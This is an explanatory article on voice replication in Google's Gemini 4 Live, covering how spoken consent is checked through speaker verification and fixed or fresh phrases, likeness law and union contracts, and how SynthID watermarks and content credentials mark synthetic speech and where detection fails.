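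Criminals may be able to use a replicated voice without an account of their own. Suppose a hotel chain's programmer accidentally publishes the key to its Tier 3 project. If the live model stores voices as text-to-speech does, anyone who finds the key could look up the founder's voice in the project and generate any speech with it. The account would be in good standing, and the founder would have consented to the copy. OpenAI tells its developers to keep their keys on a trusted server, which is also sensible for anyone who holds a copy of someone's voice.

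An agency with a Tier 3 project could build telephone assistants for hundreds of dentists and estate agents, none of whom would need a Google account. Google would have the agency's payment record, but it would have to rely on the agency to find out who had asked for each voice and why.

A developer can meet Google's access conditions and still use a voice dishonestly. For example, a debt collection firm that has paid Google's invoices for ten years and has an actor's valid recorded consent could use the actor's voice to falsely tell debtors they are about to be arrested. Google would have to discover the abuse from the calls themselves or from complaints.

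The same threshold can keep out people with good reasons to copy a voice. A man losing his speech to motor neurone disease might want to record his voice while he still can and use it in conversation later. But he is a consumer, he may not have $1,000 to spend on cloud computing, and if the September list still applies, he won't be eligible if he lives in the UK. Unless a charity or company with a Tier 3 project gives him access, he will have to use another service.

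## Consent: how it is checked and what it covers

A developer with access to voice replication also needs a consent recording, in which the voice's owner agrees aloud to the replication. Constantin reported that for Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech, Google compares the speaker in that recording with the speaker in the reference recording before it creates the voice. TestingCatalog and IT Home reported only that Google verifies spoken consent for Gemini 4 Live, so it is unclear whether the live model uses the same procedure.

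### From the statement to the voice

Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* describes a fuller procedure for Google's older cloning product, Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice. If the novelist's publisher uses that product, the novelist first records a fixed statement, for which Google allows ten seconds. In English, she says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to Google using it "to create a synthetic voice model". She then records up to ten seconds of other speech as the reference.

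Google Cloud advises making both recordings in the same surroundings, without background noise. Developers have to use Google's consent statement, which comes in 25 languages. Ukrainian isn't one of them, so a Ukrainian speaker would have to consent in another language. Neither Constantin's report on Gemini 3.8 nor the launch coverage of Gemini 4 Live quotes a statement, so Google may have kept the Chirp 3 sentence for Gemini or written a new one.

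A speech recognition program transcribes the consent recording, and another program compares the transcript with the required sentence. For its own custom voices, OpenAI rejects a recording that differs from the script in any way, so a speaker who says "my voice" instead of "this voice" would have to start again. This is inconvenient, but it means the software doesn't have to determine whether a loosely worded answer amounts to a yes.

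Speaker verification compares the recorded consent statement with the voice sample, and the service refuses to make the copy if the two seem to come from different people. Without this check, an intern at the publisher could copy the novelist's voice by reading out the correct statement and submitting it with one of the novelist's radio interviews.

Speechify, which sells synthetic speech, gives developers a different error message for each kind of failure, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. One means that the speaker misread the phrase, another that the wrong person read it, and a third that the software can't use the recording, for example because it is mostly silence.

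If the novelist passes the consent check, the publisher gets a copy of her voice. With Chirp 3, the copy is a key, a long string of text that represents the voice. The publisher's software sends the key with each new passage, and she takes no further part. Google Cloud also lets developers use a key made from American English to produce speech in German, French, Spanish or Portuguese, so a consent statement in English can lead to a copy that speaks languages the voice's owner doesn't understand.

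### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification usually works with speaker embeddings. The software computes one from the consent recording, c, and another from the reference recording, r. It accepts the pair if

cos(c, r) > τ

where cos(c, r) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and τ (tau) is a threshold that the service chooses in advance. In the toy example of the novelist and her brother, any threshold between 0.32 and 0.98 would tell the two speakers apart.

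In practice, the right speaker's scores overlap with other people's. The novelist might record her consent with a heavy cold, which lowers her score against her own reference recording. Her sister might sound much more like her than her brother does. Wherever the service sets the threshold, it will sometimes turn away the right speaker (a false rejection) or let through the wrong one (a false acceptance).

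In a hypothetical test, a service runs its software on 1,000 pairs of recordings in which the same person speaks twice and 1,000 pairs with two different speakers.

| Threshold τ | Same-speaker pairs rejected | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 in 1,000 | 90 in 1,000 |
| 0.45 | 10 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 80 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

At a threshold of 0.45, both error rates are 1 per cent. Researchers call this the equal error rate and use it to compare systems, but a service has no particular reason to operate at that point. If a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which have a consent statement from the wrong person, a threshold of 0.45 would reject 99 honest speakers and let through one of the 100 bad requests. Lowering it to 0.30 would reject only about 20 honest speakers but let through nine bad requests. Raising it to 0.60 would reject 792 honest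 speakers and let through about one in every 1,000 bad requests.

The higher threshold is probably worth the trouble for voice cloning. Most honest speakers can record the statement again, while a false acceptance gives somebody a reusable copy of another person's voice. But the check is harder for some people to pass. A man with motor neurone disease may want to use good recordings from before his illness as the reference. If his speech has since changed, his consent recording may not match them however often he repeats it, and once he can't speak at all he can't make one.

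### Measured error rates

Speaker verification is now very accurate on clean recordings of real people. In 2025 Ze Li and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 0.12 per cent on the standard test from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews taken from YouTube. At that rate, a system wrongly rejects about one in 830 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and wrongly accepts about one in 830 pairs from different speakers. On a harder version, in which the speakers in each mismatched pair share a sex and nationality, the rate was 0.55 per cent, or about one in 180.

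A commercial consent check may do worse than the VoxCeleb figures. Researchers calculate the equal error rate using the test's correct answers, whereas a service must set its threshold before it knows who will use it. The celebrities interviewed in the test clips are also mostly healthy adults, and a service's users may be more varied. On the other hand, someone recording a consent statement can choose a quiet room and try again, while the people in the YouTube clips weren't recording for voice-matching software. Neither Constantin nor Google's Chirp 3 instructions give a threshold or an error rate, so the VoxCeleb figures are only a guide to what good software can do.

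Synthetic speech is much harder for these systems to reject. The 2022 Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge tested a conventional system that had an equal error rate of 1.63 per cent on human speech. When the organisers added synthetic and voice-converted speech to the recordings it should reject, the rate rose to 23.83 per cent. This isn't surprising, since the makers of that speech were trying to produce the similarity that the software measures.

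The winning entry brought the rate down to 0.13 per cent by adding a second test, for signs that the speech was artificial. The synthetic speech came from a collection published in 2019, which makes the result less reassuring. In ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest with newer material, entrants had only to tell real speech from fake. The best system trained solely on the contest's own data had an equal error rate of about 8.6 per cent, and the best one trained on outside data had a rate of about 2.6 per cent. The percentages from the two contests aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed, but the later results suggest the problem isn't solved.

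A voice match is good evidence against a mix-up of files, and against someone reading the consent statement in their own voice to copy another person's. It is weaker evidence that a person, rather than a speech synthesizer, spoke the statement. Constantin's account of Gemini 3.8 mentions matching the speaker but no test for synthetic speech, though Google may well run one without advertising it.

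### Fixed phrases and fresh ones

OpenAI's English consent phrase is the same as Chirp 3's, except that it names OpenAI instead of Google. In both, the speaker agrees to let the AI company create a voice model. Neither phrase includes the purpose of the voice or the name of the business that will use it, such as a publisher or hotel chain.

Microsoft asks for a more detailed statement for its "personal voice" feature. The speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The developer types in both names, which must match the spoken ones. If the hotel founder records this statement for the hotel, a debt collector can't easily present it as permission for itself. Microsoft calls this a consent statement, but the speaker says only that they are "aware" of the plan, which doesn't mean they agree to it.

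A fixed phrase is easy to translate and easy for a lawyer to approve, but the same recording would still satisfy the wording next year. OpenAI lets a developer use one consent recording for several voices, so an actor trying out different samples doesn't have to repeat the statement. The developer can't use a consent recording from one project to make a voice in another.

Speechify now uses a new phrase for every request. When the speaker is ready to record, the developer asks Speechify for a phrase and supplies the speaker's full name. The phrase works once, expires quickly and is valid only for that developer's account. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares the speaker with the voice sample, and keeps the recording as evidence. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says that "permission relayed by someone else does not pass". If the novelist consents in March and the publisher wants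 to make a second voice in June, she has to record a new phrase herself.

Until 23 September 2026, the day Google launched Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech, Speechify accepted a typed name and email address as proof of consent, which anyone could supply. It gave developers less than the usual 12 months' notice of the change because it considered cloning without a check "a safety liability". Voices already cloned this way still work, including any cloned without the speaker's consent.

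*Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, proposes a similar gate for developers to build into their own software. The speaker says aloud that they consent to the use of a named cloning model and reads a sentence they haven't said before. The software records directly from a microphone and doesn't accept uploaded files. This ties the consent to one occasion more firmly than a fixed phrase does, and it would have helped in the case of the intern with the radio interview.

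Hugging Face says its design still isn't foolproof, because the consent statement could be synthetic. Requiring a fresh phrase stops someone from reusing an old recording, but they could still imitate the speaker saying the new phrase. The check also works only if developers choose to include it in their software, whereas Google, OpenAI and Speechify can refuse to make the voice. These companies can refuse only on their own services, however, and other cloning tools have no check.

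Having the speaker, such as a company's founder, read a fresh consent phrase would be little trouble for Gemini 4 Live's customers. It would take an extra minute, and they will presumably make only a few voices and use them for months.

### What a passed check establishes

If the novelist passes every test, "she has consented" could mean at least three things: that she spoke the words in the recording, that she understood what the publisher would do with her voice, or that she agrees to what the voice is saying now.

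Transcription and speaker verification provide evidence only that the speaker said the words. The wording of the Chirp 3 consent statement gives some reason to think the speaker understood, since anyone who reads it in a language they know will learn that a synthetic voice is involved. No check made at the start can establish that the speaker agrees to what the voice later says, especially when a live model composes the words.

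A hotel receptionist might let her employer replicate her voice for its booking line, then leave two years later to work for a rival. Her consent recording would be genuine, and she would have known about the booking line, but her old employer's guests would still hear her voice recommending its rooms. If the live model follows the text-to-speech rules, regular use would keep the stored voice from expiring, so her departure would not stop its use unless her contract said otherwise. She also may not have felt free to refuse when her manager suggested the idea, and for this reason European data protection regulators generally doubt that an employee's consent is freely given.

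The consent check requires a recording of the speaker reading a statement, so a service that enforces it will turn down a woman who has only years of voicemail from her late father. Most people would want that result if the voicemail belonged to a stranger. It seems harsh if her father left a signed letter asking her to replicate his voice, but the Chirp 3 procedure accepts only a recording. If he had recorded the statement before he died, it would show that he agreed to a synthetic voice, but it could hardly show that he agreed to specific later uses, such as discussing her divorce with her in 2031.

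A similar problem arose in the game *Fortnite* in May 2025, when it introduced a Darth Vader who could talk to players. An earlier Gemini model wrote his lines, and ElevenLabs software spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September. Before his death, Jones had agreed to let Lucasfilm recreate his Vader voice from old recordings, and his family approved its use in the game. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic, the game's maker, quickly issued a fix. The consent was about as strong as it can be for a dead person's voice, but it is doubtful that Jones or his family had agreed to the swearing.

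A nine-year-old can pass a consent check. She can read the 21-word consent statement aloud, and the two recordings will match because she made both. The comparison doesn't establish her age, and she is unlikely to understand that a company may still be using her childhood voice when she is thirty. Her mother can understand that, but if she reads the statement instead, speaker verification should reject her because her voice is different. To handle children properly, a service needs to identify child speakers and get a parent's permission separately, or it can exclude children altogether.

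Deception is harder to detect, because the deceived speaker cooperates. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, sued the voice company Lovo in 2024. They alleged that Lovo got their recordings through a freelance website by telling Lehrman they were for academic research and Sage that they were for test radio scripts. They also alleged that Lovo then sold copies of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed many of their copyright and trademark claims but let claims under New York law go ahead.

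A compulsory statement would probably have alerted both actors, since radio scripts don't normally mention synthetic voice models. Reading the words aloud has this advantage over ticking a box in a long contract. But the statement wouldn't protect an actor who expects a synthetic voice for a museum guide and later hears it used to sell loans. The Chirp 3 wording fits both uses. Microsoft's wording would at least include the company's name, though a speaker may not know what the company does.

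The checks work best against a company that has recordings but no agreement to clone the speaker. An audiobook publisher may own 200 hours of an actor's narration and have the right to sell it, but it still needs a new recording in which the actor accepts replication. The publisher has to ask for that recording, and the actor can name a price or refuse. The Canadian voice actor Bev Standing was in a weaker position in 2021, when she sued TikTok over a synthetic voice that she said came from recordings she had made for a translation project. TikTok settled the case. If its supplier had needed her to read a consent statement, the dispute would presumably have come before the voice was in use.

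### What likeness law adds

In the United States, the law on voices comes mainly from the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law and is older than voice cloning. When the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in a Ford advertisement in the 1980s, Ford's agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate the singer's rights, even without a recording of the singer.

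Tennessee extended this kind of protection with the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), which has been in force since July 2024. The Act protects everyone's voice, not only those of celebrities. It covers both real and simulated voices, provided that listeners can readily identify the person. A voice actor who imitates a broadcaster and supplies the consent recording himself would pass a consent check honestly, but under Tennessee law the developer could still need the broadcaster's permission.

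The act also covers companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. Gemini 4 Live doesn't fit that description, since replication is a small part of it and requires consent. The right lasts for at least ten years after death, and then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially. A parent or guardian can give permission for a child. The law therefore provides for dead people and children, two cases that a spoken check handles badly, but a daughter who owns the rights to her late father's voice still can't pass a check that needs his voice.

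Congress has considered a national rule in the NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The 2025 text is still a useful example of what fuller consent might involve. It would give every individual a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A living adult could license that right for up to ten years at a time, in a signed written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a child, the licence would last at most five years, need a court's approval, and end when the child turned 18. Rights could last up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept using them. The bill would also leave older state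 laws on digital replicas, such as Tennessee's, in place.

By that standard, the Chirp 3 statement is plainly not a licence. It contains no description of the use and no end date, and the speaker doesn't sign anything. The hotel chain would also need a written agreement with its founder. The receptionist who changed jobs would be better off, though perhaps not by much, because a licence could still let the former employer use the receptionist's voice for ten years.

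Since January 2025, California has restricted contract clauses that allow a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. An old contract granting a publisher rights "in all media now known or later invented" could fail that test. Britain has no general right of publicity, so a speaker there relies more on the contract, data protection law and older rules against false endorsement.

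### Contracts and payment

Performers' unions have set more detailed rules than legislators. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers, won rules on digital replicas in its 2023 film and television contract after a strike. A producer that makes a replica with an actor's participation must get the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how the replica will be used. If the replica performs scenes for that production, the producer must generally pay the actor for the days the work would have taken in person. The contract was due to expire in June 2026, so a successor may have changed the terms.

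That formula makes sense for a film but is hard to apply to a telephone line. The hotel assistant's 500 calls a day would produce 1,000 minutes of speech, nearly 17 hours, every day of the year. No one person could speak that much every day, so "the days it would have taken" would come to at least two people's working days for each day of calls. A flat fee, by contrast, could pay the actor very little. If the chain paid $5,000 for a year, the actor would earn about 1.4 cents for each minute of speech.

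The union's 2025 video game contract, which ended another strike, added consent and disclosure rules for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike. Ongoing consent that can be suspended suits a live model well, because a live voice produces new material in every conversation. The union's separate 2024 agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voice replicas in audio advertising, requires the performer's consent for each advertisement. This comes closest to consent to what the voice says, but it depends on a finished script.

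These terms cover union work. A receptionist or company founder who lends out a voice normally has no union contract and has to negotiate alone. For a live assistant, the most useful clause may be one that limits the voice to a narrow list of subjects. The founder could allow it to handle bookings and directions but require the line to switch to a preset voice for complaints. The model would still generate the words, but there would be fewer situations in which they could embarrass the founder.

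### Withdrawing consent

A person who wants to withdraw consent usually has to go through the developer. The founder has no account with Google, and under the text-to-speech arrangements the stored voice belongs to the hotel chain's project. OpenAI provides for voices to be deleted or revoked, after which developers' requests to use them fail. However, its instructions are for developers and don't give the speaker a way to revoke a voice directly.

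Deletion is simplest when the AI company stores the voice. Chirp 3 keys are harder to delete because the developer stores them, and Google Cloud says several devices can use the same key at once. If the novelist withdraws her consent, the publisher has to find and delete every copy of the key, and she has to trust that it did. This is less of a problem with Gemini 3.8's text-to-speech keys because they stop working after seven days.

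If a company relies on consent under European data protection law, the person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The company doesn't have to undo what it lawfully did before the withdrawal. In the United States, much depends on the contract. An actor who has accepted payment for a three-year licence generally can't cancel it after one year because they dislike the advertisements. An employer could avoid the worst disputes by agreeing at the outset to delete an employee's voice within, say, 30 days of their departure.

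A replicated voice is in one respect easier to withdraw from a live assistant than from an audiobook, which listeners keep even if the publisher deletes the replica. The hotel line generates new speech for each call, so once the chain chooses a preset voice, new callers no longer hear the founder's voice, though the chain or its guests may have kept recordings of earlier calls.

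## How replicated speech is marked as synthetic

A recording of the hotel founder's replicated voice can outlast the founder's consent, and someone who hears it years later may not realise it is synthetic. Google describes two marks that could help identify such recordings. SynthID is a watermark in the audio that people can't hear but software can detect. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file, in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

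### What Google says about Gemini 4 Live

Constantin reported two marks for Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech, and one of them, SynthID, very probably covers Gemini 4 Live too. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Audio* page the day after the model's release, "all audio outputs from our models" carry SynthID. The page doesn't name Gemini 4 Live, but it covers live dialogue and describes a feature that matches the new model's proactive video.

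Google had also watermarked live speech before Gemini 4 Live. *Google Gemini Live Translate Keeps Your Voice While Speaking Another Language* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that translated audio from Gemini 3.5 Live Translate carried a SynthID watermark.

There is much less evidence that replicated speech from Gemini 4 Live has content credentials. Google DeepMind doesn't mention them on the *Gemini Audio* page, and McNeal's launch report doesn't cover marking at all. The speech may have them in some form, but Google has documented them only for replicated voices in text-to-speech.

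The SynthID watermark and the credentials could carry different information. A hotel's audio gets the watermark whether it uses the preset voice Kore or a copy of its founder's voice, so finding the watermark doesn't show that the voice belongs to a real person. The credentials can hold that detail, but Constantin's report doesn't cover what Google writes in them.

### How a sound can carry a watermark

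When Google DeepMind introduced SynthID for audio in 2023, it said the software converts sound into a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the chart and converts the result back into sound. The exact pattern is secret, but a much simpler watermark shows why this method can work.

Digital speech is a list of samples, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Say that a typical sample has a size of 1. The service keeps a secret pattern w of the same length, in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random, and adds a very quiet copy of it to the speech:

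yᵢ = sᵢ + a × wᵢ

If a is 0.01, the watermark is a hundredth of the size of the speech. A detector that has the pattern multiplies each sample by the matching entry and takes the average:

score = (y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ + … + yₙwₙ) / n

The speech has no relation to the pattern, so its products are negative about as often as positive and nearly cancel. The watermark's products don't cancel, because wᵢ × wᵢ is always 1 and so each product is 0.01. Unmarked speech therefore scores about 0 and marked speech about 0.01.

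The cancelling is never perfect, and over n samples chance typically moves the score by about 1/√n. For one second of audio at 24,000 samples a second, that is 0.0065, not much less than the watermark's own 0.01. Over ten seconds it falls to 0.002. If the service sets the threshold for a match at three times this chance variation, about one unmarked clip in 740 will pass, and longer marked clips will be more likely to pass than shorter ones.

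| Length of the clip | Chance variation in the score | Threshold | Marked clips that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0065 | 0.019 | 7% |
| 3 seconds | 0.0037 | 0.011 | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 0.0020 | 0.006 | 97% |

These figures apply to the toy and don't measure SynthID's accuracy, but the trade-offs are fairly general. A louder watermark is easier to detect but also easier to hear, and setting the threshold involves the same kind of compromise as in speaker verification.

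Newer systems replace the fixed pattern with neural networks. In Meta's AudioSeal, from 2024, one network adds the watermark and another detects it. Engineers train the two together while software distorts the audio in between, for example with noise or compression, which makes the watermark more likely to survive those particular distortions. AudioSeal's detector scores each sample of the audio separately, so it can locate one synthetic sentence inside a genuine interview. Google's tools also locate the watermark within a recording. In Google's example, they detect SynthID between 10 and 20 seconds.

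A live model has to add the watermark without a noticeable delay, and at Gemini 4 Live's speed, even an extra tenth of a second would be noticeable. ElevenLabs, a voice company that uses SynthID for its own synthetic speech, found in tests that the watermark added no delay before the first sound.

### What content credentials add

Suppose Google attaches content credentials to a chapter of the novelist's audiobook. Its software computes a hash of the audio, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one sample. The software puts the hash in a record of how the file was made and signs the record with a key that only Google has. Anyone can use Google's public certificate to confirm that Google signed the record and that the audio still matches it.

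The Gemini app can display such a record. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app shows which company signed the record, a summary of the edits and whether AI was involved. If someone has changed the file without updating the record, the app reports the credentials as invalid.

Metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the audio. A program that converts the chapter to another format may not copy the metadata, and the new file then looks like any other file without credentials. According to InfoQ (2026), a watermark lasts better when a file changes, while metadata can hold more information. ElevenLabs has suggested combining them. Software that finds a watermark in a file that has lost its metadata could use it to look up the original credentials and reattach them, an arrangement known in the C2PA standard as a soft binding.

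Ordinary audio editing can also invalidate credentials. When a publisher joins separate turns into a dialogue between two replicated voices, Google advises first stripping the header from each WAV file or requesting raw audio without one. Any credentials that came with the separate turns would not match the finished dialogue, so the publisher would need editing software that signs a new record.

### Who can look for SynthID

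Google opened its SynthID Detector website to users worldwide in October 2026, after previously limiting it to selected testers (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Visitors sign in and upload a file. The site accepts six audio formats, including WAV, MP3 and M4A (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It deletes the file after giving the result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.

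The Gemini app offers a similar check, with limits that Google published before the website opened. A user could check about ten audio files in any 24 hours, up to three hours of audio in total. Each file had to be under 100 MB and shorter than an hour. An uncompressed file at the text-to-speech models' usual quality reaches 100 MB after about 35 minutes, so a user might have to compress a longer recording first. Heavy compression makes the watermark harder to find.

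Both tools work on uploaded files, which suits a person with one suspicious voicemail but not a bank that wants to check its incoming calls. The website's terms also forbid automated bulk checking. InfoQ reported that organisations could register for early access to an API, which would presumably suit a bank better, but the bank would still need Google to support checks on live audio to get a result before the call ended.

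A tool can also miss synthetic audio because it can't read the watermark of the company that generated it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, as partners whose content the website recognises, with Apple to follow. The list doesn't include ElevenLabs, which warned in August 2026 in *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* that Google's checking tools couldn't yet read the SynthID watermarks in ElevenLabs audio. The company also says its own detector can't read watermarks from Google or the other partners.

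A father who receives a voicemail in his daughter's voice might upload it to Google's website and be reassured when it finds no watermark, even though the recording has one from ElevenLabs. He would have to try both companies' detectors, and neither could identify voices from the many tools that add no watermark.

### One sentence on the telephone

Suppose a guest phones the hotel and the assistant says, in the founder's replicated voice, "Your room will be ready from three o'clock." The sentence lasts about three seconds, and the audio loses much of its detail before it reaches the guest.

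Gemini 4 Live generates the speech on Google's computers, presumably with SynthID already in it, and sends it to the hotel's telephone system in small pieces. Google's text-to-speech guide describes streamed audio as raw samples without a header, and earlier versions of the Live API also returned raw samples. Such a stream has no place for content credentials. Google could send a signed record separately, but the hotel's system would have to be able to process it.

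The telephone system then converts the sound for the network. A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second at 8 bits each, in a format called mu-law in North America and Japan and A-law in most other places. Text-to-speech normally produces 24,000 samples a second at 16 bits, so the line carries a sixth of the data. It can't carry any frequency above 4,000 hertz, which is why "s" and "f" are hard to tell apart on the phone. The conversion removes any part of the watermark above that limit, and it would also remove any remaining metadata, because an ordinary call carries only sound.

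The toy system spreads its watermark evenly over all frequencies, so the phone line leaves only a third of the useful samples. The chance of finding the watermark in this three-second sentence falls from 38 per cent to 7 per cent. A detector would need 30 seconds of speech to do as well as it did with ten seconds of the original.

If the guest is using a mobile phone, another program probably compresses the call again. An older mobile format uses about 12,000 bits a second, roughly a thirtieth of the original. Such formats save data by discarding details that listeners won't miss, and an inaudible watermark is one such detail. Newer "HD voice" calls keep a wider range of frequencies and should damage the watermark less.

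The guest has the phone on speaker in the kitchen with the tap running. To check whether the voice is synthetic, she would have to record the call, perhaps on a second phone across the table, which would add the room's echo and the noise of the water. After the call, she could upload the recording to Google's website.

SynthID's watermark may well survive a telephone call. ElevenLabs says it withstands compression, clipping and changes of speed, and Google says it usually survives compression and other alterations. But neither company has published a detection rate for speech sent over the phone.

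### Independent tests of audio watermarks

Outside researchers have tested many audio watermarks, though mostly ones whose code is public. AudioMarkBench, published by Hongbin Liu and colleagues in 2024, tested three leading systems on speech from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, using speakers of different languages, ages and sexes. The researchers altered the watermarked speech in 15 ways, ranging from changes anyone might make to a file to attacks by someone who knows how the detector works. All three systems had weaknesses, and the researchers called for watermarks that are more robust and fairer across groups of speakers.

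In 2025 Yizhu Wen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of nine watermarking systems, which they rebuilt from public code. They tested the systems on three collections of audio against 22 types of alteration, in 109 variations. Some alterations were digital, while others involved playing the sound aloud and recording it again. None of the systems survived every test.

A watermark that fails one extreme test out of 109 may still survive most phone calls. RAW-Bench, also from 2025, by Yigitcan Özer and colleagues, tested four systems in conditions closer to ordinary use, applying compression, background noise and reverberation to speech, music and environmental sounds. Training a system on such distortions generally made it more robust, but some forms of compression caused trouble even for systems that had trained on them, and reverberation badly affected certain systems.

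Patrick O'Reilly and colleagues showed in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) that someone who knows nothing about a speech watermark can deliberately remove it with little loss of sound quality. They tested leading systems that add the watermark to finished audio. SynthID, as Google DeepMind described it in 2023, works the same way, so there's some reason to think it shares this weakness, but they didn't test it.

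Google's best published figure for watermark detection is for pictures. Rijo cites a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind researchers reported detecting a version of the image watermark for outside partners in 99.72 per cent of cases after the most damaging changes they tried, compared with 83.37 per cent for the next best method. In both cases the detector wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in 1,000. This is impressive, but Google ran the test itself, and a test on pictures doesn't show whether a watermark in speech would survive a telephone call.

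### When few calls are synthetic

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false matches if very few of the calls it checks contain watermarked speech. As an invented example, suppose a bank could run a SynthID detector on all 100,000 calls it receives in a day, and 50 of them contain watermarked speech from a Google model. The detector correctly flags 90 per cent of those, or 45 calls. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,950, or about 100 calls.

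The bank therefore gets 145 matches, of which 45 are right. In general, the share of matches that are right is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of calls with the watermark, t is the proportion of those that the detector finds, and f is its false-positive rate. The last of these matters enormously when p is small.

| False-positive rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
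|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 45 | 1 | 98% |

Rijo reports that, according to the Detector website's FAQ, the system can "in very rare cases" find a watermark that isn't there. Google gives no rate for audio, so "very rare" could fit any row of the table except perhaps the top one.

Suppose another 200 of the day's calls contain synthetic speech from tools that add no watermark. The detector misses these calls, so the bank identifies only 45 of its 250 synthetic calls, or 18 per cent. Few of the 45 may be fraudulent. Some could come from customers who have lost their speech and use replicas of their old voices, and others from assistants that ring the bank on a customer's behalf. If two of the 45 are fraudulent, the bank's staff have to check 145 alerts to find them.

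A match is more conclusive when the detector is used on a single suspicious recording. If the father with the voicemail thinks there is a one in four chance that it came from a Google model, a match from the same detector, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, would raise that to 99.7 per cent. The detector is as accurate as it was at the bank, but he had much more reason for suspicion before he used it.

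### What a result can establish

A SynthID match is strong evidence that a Google model produced or edited at least part of the audio. If the match comes from the public website, the model could also belong to one of Google's partners. A match doesn't establish wrongdoing, since every call to the hotel's booking line and the novelist's authorised audiobook would also produce one.

A match also doesn't mean that the words are false. When the Portuguese engineer speaks to her supplier in Osaka through live translation, the Japanese audio should carry SynthID even though she did say, in Portuguese, that the parts can't arrive before May. If the two companies later go to court over the delivery date, the watermark would be evidence that a machine produced the Japanese sentence, but it wouldn't settle whether the machine translated her correctly.

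Unmarked audio isn't necessarily human, and Google's guidance on this is inconsistent. Its help page for the Gemini app says that if the app finds no watermark, Google AI didn't create or edit the image or video. The Detector website's FAQ says that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, because the file may come from a model without SynthID or heavy changes may have damaged the watermark. The FAQ's answer is better, and the help page partly supports it further down, where it says that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable.

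Someone might also try to plant a watermark in a genuine recording. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of forgery as well as watermark removal. A politician recorded taking a bribe would benefit if a detector reported that the recording came from an AI model. A court or newsroom would therefore be unwise to rely on a match alone, and Google's FAQ recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

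By May 2026 Google had watermarked 60,000 years of audio, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Nearly all of that audio must be harmless, so the watermark is most useful when someone already has a reason to ask where a recording came from.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made some of this marking a legal requirement. It sets separate rules for providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, and for deployers, who use one in their work.

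| Who | Duty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that talks to people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Doesn't apply where this is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that machines can detect it as artificial | Doesn't apply to standard editing aids |
| Deployer of a system that makes deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | Lighter for evidently artistic or fictional work |

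In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to give systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which dates from June, would have qualified for the extra time. Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech came out too late to qualify, as did Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December, the day the extension ended.

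The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. It doesn't prescribe a particular watermark or metadata format. Under the first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in December 2025, providers would combine metadata with an inaudible or invisible watermark, since neither was enough alone. Google's marking of replicated voices in text-to-speech fits that approach well, but a live stream that carries only SynthID fits it less well. Google could argue that credentials aren't feasible on a phone call.

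Interoperability looks like the weaker point. Google and ElevenLabs use the same watermarking technology, yet in August neither company's detector could read the other's watermarks. Legislators can't have intended this, although the wording about feasibility gives companies plenty of leeway.

For the hotel, the disclosure duties matter more than the watermark, which guests can't hear. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing copy of the founder's voice on the booking line probably meets that definition. If so, the hotel chain would have to disclose the copy clearly, no later than when the guest first hears it. The chain may also count as a provider, because it builds the assistant and offers it under its own name. One sentence at the start of the call, such as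 "I'm an automated assistant using a copy of our founder's voice", would meet both duties.

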